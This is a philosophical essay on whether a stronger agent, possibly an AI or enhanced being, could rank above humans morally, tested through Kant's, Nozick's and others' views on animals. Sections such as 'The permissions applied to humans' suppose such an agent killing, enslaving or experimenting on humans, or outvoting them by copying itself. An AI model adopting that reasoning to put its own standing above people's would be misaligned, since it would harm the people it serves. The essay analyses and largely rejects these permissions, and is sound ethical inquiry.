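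In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick tests this idea with the case of a couple who have already had as many children as their society allows. They propose to have one more and eat it when it is three, and they point out that otherwise it will never exist. Nozick replies that once a person exists, he has claims even against those who created him in order to violate those claims. This seems right, and it would apply equally to an agent that bred humans for its own purposes.

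Kant holds that subjects must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. He therefore derives the sovereign's right to call on them to fight from the sovereign's duty to them. *Toward Perpetual Peace* describes rulers who ignore this. When a Greek emperor offered to settle a quarrel with a Bulgarian prince by a duel, the prince answered that a blacksmith with tongs doesn't pick red-hot iron out of the fire with his hands, meaning that he had soldiers to fight for him. Kant remarks bitterly that while some peoples eat the enemies they defeat, European states have found a better use for theirs, as tools for still larger wars (8:354–355).

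On the same page, Kant quotes a Gallic prince who said that nature gives the stronger a prerogative over the weaker, who ought to obey. Kant treats this as a joke about right, but he is serious when he says that the human being who takes the sheep's pelt has a prerogative too. Strength cannot be the basis for that prerogative, or the prince would have been correct. For Kant, the difference is that the sheep lacks reason.

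Good behaviour by the stronger agent would not satisfy Kant either. Korsgaard explains that, for Kant, people without enforceable rights keep what they have only because the strong allow it, even if the strong never touch it (6:312). In *The Science of Right*, Kant goes further about states and says that a country can injure a weaker neighbour merely by being much more powerful. Humans could therefore demand that the agent live with them under common laws. But laws need someone to enforce them, and nobody could do that against an agent stronger than everyone else. Kant faces a similar problem with sovereigns, whom he thinks nobody may punish, and he does not solve it.

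### Nozick's intermediate status

All this assumes that only one line matters, with rational beings on one side and everything else on the other. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book from which *Constraints and Animals* comes, asks how we could know that there isn't another line above us. Nozick distinguishes three moral statuses:

1. Nobody may sacrifice the being for the sake of any other.
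2. Others may sacrifice it, but only for the sake of beings higher on the scale.
3. Others may sacrifice it for the sake of beings at its own level or higher.

Nozick distinguishes beings that may not be sacrificed for any other being (status 1), beings that may be sacrificed only for higher beings (status 2), and beings that may also be sacrificed for others at their own level (status 3). People usually assume that they have status 1 and animals have status 3, but Nozick writes, "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" Nobody has met a higher being, so a theory that puts humans in status 2 has the same implications as Kant's in nearly every case people have faced. We formed our convictions about murder and slavery from such cases, so we can't use them to tell which theory is true.

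The two theories also differ about what humans may do to each other. If humans have status 2, a man may not sacrifice his neighbour to save himself, but he might be allowed to hand the neighbour over to the higher beings for their benefit. On Kant's view he may not hand him over, because the neighbour is an end in itself for everyone, whoever benefits.

Nozick then imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development as children and then go through fourteen more. The visitors say they may sacrifice humans for their own well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. They didn't see this as children, and they cannot explain their reasoning to us because we are too primitive to follow it. Nozick notes that later stages are not always better, since senility also comes after the earlier ones.

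Kant's more principled answer is that a moral law is one that every rational being can give itself. If humans cannot, even in principle, understand why anyone may sacrifice them, they could not give themselves a law that permits it. And since he believes that reason is the same in all rational beings, the visitors would be mistaken to think it a moral law, however clever they were.

That reply depends on the belief that reason is the same in everyone, which readers may find hard to accept about creatures they have never met. Kant could respond that morality, unlike advanced mathematics, leaves less room for hidden further stages, because he thinks ordinary people with no training already know what they ought to do (4:404). But someone who finds fourteen more stages conceivable is unlikely to think this settles the question.

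Nozick also asks why crossing any particular threshold should matter so much. A being that can agree to rules limiting its conduct can observe limits, but this doesn't show which limits others should observe towards it. He suspects that what matters is a combination of abilities that lets someone guide their whole life by an idea of what it should be. Nozick doesn't say whether this capacity comes in degrees. A woman who shapes eighty years by her own idea of a good life seems to be living her own life just as much as a being that plans for a thousand years is.

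### Whether anything could rank above a person

Philosophers have returned to this question because of human enhancement, the use of technology to increase people's abilities. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, starts from the American philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that enhancement can make a person more able but cannot give her a higher moral status. For Buchanan, moral status depends on having a capacity for practical reasoning, or for holding others to account and answering to them, and not on how well someone uses it. Similarly, where the voting age is eighteen, an eighty-year-old gets one vote, the same as an eighteen-year-old.

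McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, approaches enhancement through the difficulty of explaining why humans with severe cognitive disabilities are inviolable if animals with similar abilities are not. He thinks beings with a status above ours are possible. According to Agar, he argues that inviolability comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to stop its reactor from destroying a town. If so, humans have a very high degree of inviolability, but not an absolute one, so other beings could have a higher degree. Even if saving some very large number of innocent humans would justify killing one innocent human, it might not justify killing one of these higher beings.

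Kant rejects the premise, at least about punishment. He calls it Pharisaic to say that one man should die rather than a whole people perish (6:331–332). If he would say the same about the power station, then no number of people saved could justify sacrificing one person, and a higher being could not be more inviolable than a human. Few people are willing to go that far. But accepting an exception for large enough numbers only makes a higher status possible. All persons might still be inviolable to the same very high degree. Even McMahan's higher beings could not treat humans as Kant lets people treat sheep, because a human would still be almost inviolable.

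Agar defends the idea of a higher status with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas between two kinds of threshold. No improvement above a *strong* threshold changes status, whereas a large enough improvement above a *weak* one could, though moderate improvements don't. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with somewhat different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but sends the best to the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans could have equal status and a vastly more rational being could still rank above them.

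This shows that a higher status is coherent, but not what it would depend on. Buchanan complains that nobody has described this. Agar answers that nobody could, because if the relevant ability is a kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood it could do it and would already have the higher status. He proposes that humans should in principle defer to minds better than their own, just as he accepts on mathematicians' authority that 0.99 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

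Deference is much easier to defend in arithmetic. A mathematician who says that 0.99 recurring equals 1 gains nothing from being believed, whereas the superior beings would be asking humans to accept sacrifices for their benefit. Agar does specify that the beings must be sincere, but people who profit from a belief often hold it sincerely. He also observes that those with the lower status might notice that they suffered more often than their superiors without understanding why. From where they stood, a justified hierarchy would look exactly like exploitation. (Agar himself concludes that people should not risk creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody is obliged to bring them into existence.)

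In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways an AI system or enhanced human might come to matter more than an ordinary human. It might have far more of something that already counts, such as happiness or rationality. It might have a property that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Or it might be hard to count. For example, a being that splits into a hundred copies and later merges might deserve the consideration due to one person, a hundred or some number in between.

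Schwitzgebel thinks having more of what counts may not be enough, because we don't give extra weight to people who feel more joy or reason better. Plausibly, everyone above a certain level has full status, so superhumans who exceed it would be our equals. The inconceivable property is harder for a Kantian to dismiss, but Schwitzgebel acknowledges that anyone who bases moral standing on a single thing, as Kant does, can resist it. The counting problem would not turn humans into things either, because no number of persons may use someone merely as a means. It could matter in politics, though, because if Kant's laws need the people's consent, an agent that could multiply itself before an election could outvote everyone else.

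A critic might ask why having less rationality than a human should lower a being's status if having more never raises it. Kant can answer that, for him, status has no degrees on either side of the threshold, so a dog is not a lower grade of person. The objection is harder for Wood to answer, because he wants people to respect the parts of rational nature that a dog has. If having only part of what reason requires earns a being only part of the respect, a stronger agent could say that humans have only part of what *its* reasoning requires. Korsgaard avoids this difficulty because she bases animals' claims on things being good or bad for them, and a human's pain remains bad for the human however intelligent anyone else is.

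### The permissions applied to humans

Now suppose that the agent counts as persons only beings with some ability that humans lack. It recognizes duties with regard to humans but none to them, and it faithfully applies Kant's rules on animals to humans, including the rules in his lectures. Kant would say that the agent has misclassified humans, so the verdicts below follow from his reasoning about animals only once someone makes that mistake.

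| | What the agent may do to humans | What it still may not do | What Kant requires between persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Killing** | Kill any number of them, for almost any purpose | Torment them, or kill them merely to destroy | Nobody may kill an innocent person, however gently |
| **Work** | Own and confine them, and make them work without consent or pay | Strain them beyond their strength, or cast them off after long service | A contract for a definite kind and amount of work |
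| **Experiments** | Cause agony for a good purpose, or do painless things out of curiosity | Cause avoidable agony for mere speculation | A court must refuse dangerous experiments even on a condemned man who agrees to them |

Kant's ban on torment would rule out more when applied to humans than to sheep, because humans can dread death for weeks in advance and sheep presumably cannot. An agent that announced which people it would kill next month would certainly break the ban, but it could comply by not telling them. Nozick asks in *Constraints and Animals* whether utilitarians would allow someone to kill people painlessly in the night if he didn't announce it first. The agent could do this without violating Kant's ban.

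The people left behind would grieve and be afraid, and the agent would have to take that suffering into account too. This might give it a reason to spare a woman whose family loves her, but not if it killed the whole family at once while they slept. A rule that forbids only the suffering that killing causes can therefore be easier to obey by killing everyone in a village than by killing one person.

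**Work.** Kant's rule against working animals beyond their strength would have protected the enslaved people on the Caribbean sugar islands from part of what their owners did to them. Kant mentions in *The Science of Right* that masters there used up their workers' powers (6:330), and the rule would have forbidden forcing people to work until they collapsed. But it would have allowed the slavery itself if the masters had kept to a tolerable working day.

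Most people would be miserable as slaves, and the rule against cruelty could apply if their misery was visible. The agent might prevent that misery by changing the people. Nozick wonders whether it would be all right to use genetic engineering to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot, and whether the domestication of animals was something similar. Kant's rule for animals doesn't condemn such breeding, but his account of persons does, because he thinks nobody can become property, even by agreeing to it.

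A human who had served the agent for forty years would have earned its gratitude. The agent should keep him in his old age and not kill him for being useless, just as a master should keep his old dog. This might be the most valuable protection in the scheme, but it would not help anyone the agent had never employed.

**Experiments.** Suppose the agent wants to cure a disease that kills its own kind, and can do so only by causing several hundred humans severe pain. It could justify this cruelty in the same way Kant thought vivisectionists could justify theirs. It should use anaesthetics where it can and look for another way, but it wouldn't have to weigh the humans' pain against the benefit. If it were only curious about how a human brain works, it could anaesthetize a man, examine him and kill him before he woke.

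Kant is far stricter about persons. He describes a proposal to spare a condemned criminal who agrees to undergo dangerous experiments and survives them, so that doctors might learn something valuable to everybody. He says a court would reject the idea with scorn (6:331–332). His stated reason is that justice stops being justice if people can trade it for something else, but on the same page he says that even a criminal's personality protects him from being treated merely as a means. If the rules for animals applied to people, the doctors would not need the man's agreement, and he would not need to have committed a crime.

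An agent might go beyond these rules and treat humans very kindly, yet still not let them choose how to live. Korsgaard describes a prince whom others protect and cherish as a precious object but never allow to do anything he chooses. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant insists that nobody may force their own idea of happiness on another person, and he calls a government that looks after its subjects as a father looks after his children the greatest despotism imaginable. On his view, a well-fed horse has no such complaint, because it has no conception of happiness that anyone could override.

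### What the agent would have to be like

Even the limited protection in the table depends on the agent's psychology, because it rests on Kant's argument about shared feeling. That argument can protect humans from a stronger agent only if all of these are true:

1. The agent has shared feeling, so that another's suffering moves it.
2. Human suffering can arouse this feeling.
3. Ignoring human suffering would weaken the feeling.
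4. The agent would then find it harder to act as it should.

Kant was discussing human beings and took all four points for granted, so he didn't list them. They are often true of us, but might not be true of a very different agent.

Human suffering would move the stronger agent only if the agent recognised it. People feel for a yelping dog far more readily than for a fish that dies silently on the deck. A much faster or stranger mind might overlook human distress just as easily. It might also misread humans, as the owner in Müller's example misreads his panicking cat. The agent could be very tender towards its own kind and still never notice that humans were in distress.

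It is just as uncertain whether ignoring humans would weaken the agent's feeling. Nozick doubts that harming animals makes people dangerous to each other. He compares harming them to hitting a baseball, which doesn't make a player more likely to hit someone's head. The comparison leaves out the sympathy that people have to suppress when they hurt an animal. But suppressing it damages people because of a human weakness, which is that we can't turn our sympathy off for a while and get it back undamaged. An agent that could do this could torment humans without losing anything it needed later.

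The most troubling result is that the more reliably a stronger agent did its duty, the less the argument in §17 would protect humans it didn't recognize as persons. Kant thinks sympathy is useful because humans don't always do their duty just because it is their duty. In the *Groundwork* he contrasts the human will with a holy will, which has no inclinations that could lead it astray, so commands don't apply to it (4:414). An agent whose will was close to this would always do its duty to everyone it recognized as a person, without help from feeling. It would then have no feeling that it needed to protect, so the argument would give it no reason to spare those humans pain.

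A defender of Kant might appeal to another duty in §17, the duty to preserve one's capacity to love beautiful things without wanting to use them. An agent that admired humans as we admire crystals would have a reason not to destroy them pointlessly, but this reason also depends on the agent's feelings, and it wouldn't protect people from destruction that served a purpose. If the agent enjoyed hurting humans, Svoboda's argument that people develop a vice by enjoying others' pain might apply to it. Neither argument would apply to an agent that was indifferent to humans.

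### Humans can object

Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* uses the comparison to criticize how people treat animals. It quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who thinks people reassure themselves about intelligent machines by saying that true consciousness lies in perception and emotion, which humans share with other animals. Yet the essay argues that people cage and kill animals on the basis of their own superior intelligence, and deny them the generosity that people might expect from AI.

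Anyone who thinks that intelligence gives humans the right to use animals has no good answer to a more intelligent agent that wants to use humans. Kant has an answer, because he never based the right on intelligence. But someone who says, like O'Gieblyn's anxious humans, that feeling makes us special has given up Kant's answer. Sheep feel too, so that person can object to an agent's treatment of humans only on grounds that also count against much of what humans do to sheep.

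For a Kantian, the comparison with animals fails because humans can reason, speak and make claims. A sheep can struggle when the shepherd seizes it, but it can't tell him that he has no right to its pelt. A woman seized by a stronger agent can tell it that it has no right to use her, give her reasons and ask for the agent's. She can also make promises, and hold the agent to its promises or release it from them. On Kant's account, her will can put others under an obligation. An agent that recognized only duties regarding her, and none to her, would make the reverse of the mistake Kant calls an amphiboly, which is to take a duty regarding a being for a duty to it.

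A stronger agent might well rely on humans' ability to answer for what they do while denying that this ability matters. It would be treating humans as having that ability if it gave them instructions, accepted their word and blamed them for breaking it. A rider can train and punish a horse, but can't sensibly accuse it of breaking a promise. Buchanan holds that the ability to answer for one's actions is what makes someone a person.

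A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's essay imagines a mutation that turns cows into brilliant inventors and conspirators who could stage an uprising and take our place in the food chain. The reader thinks people would feel entitled to exterminate them. Kant would first want to know whether the cows were only cunning or could also ask whether their uprising was just. If they could ask that, they would be persons. Kant thinks that a person who feels threatened by another, when the two share no common law, may demand that the other either join him under one or go away (8:349). Humans would have to offer the cows that choice, and a stronger agent that felt threatened by humans would have to offer it to us.

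Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't object for themselves, so the comparison with animals fits them more closely than it fits other humans. Kant's answer for babies relies on the kind of being they are. Schwitzgebel mentions a similar answer for people with disabilities, that they might have full status because they belong to humanity as a whole. An agent that accepted only what each individual could say for itself would find both answers unconvincing, and would owe a baby no more than Kant thinks we owe a lamb.

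Being able to object gives humans a claim, but it doesn't make a stronger agent listen. The people enslaved on the sugar islands could reason and say that they were being wronged. Their owners, who were also human, could understand these arguments but kept them enslaved.
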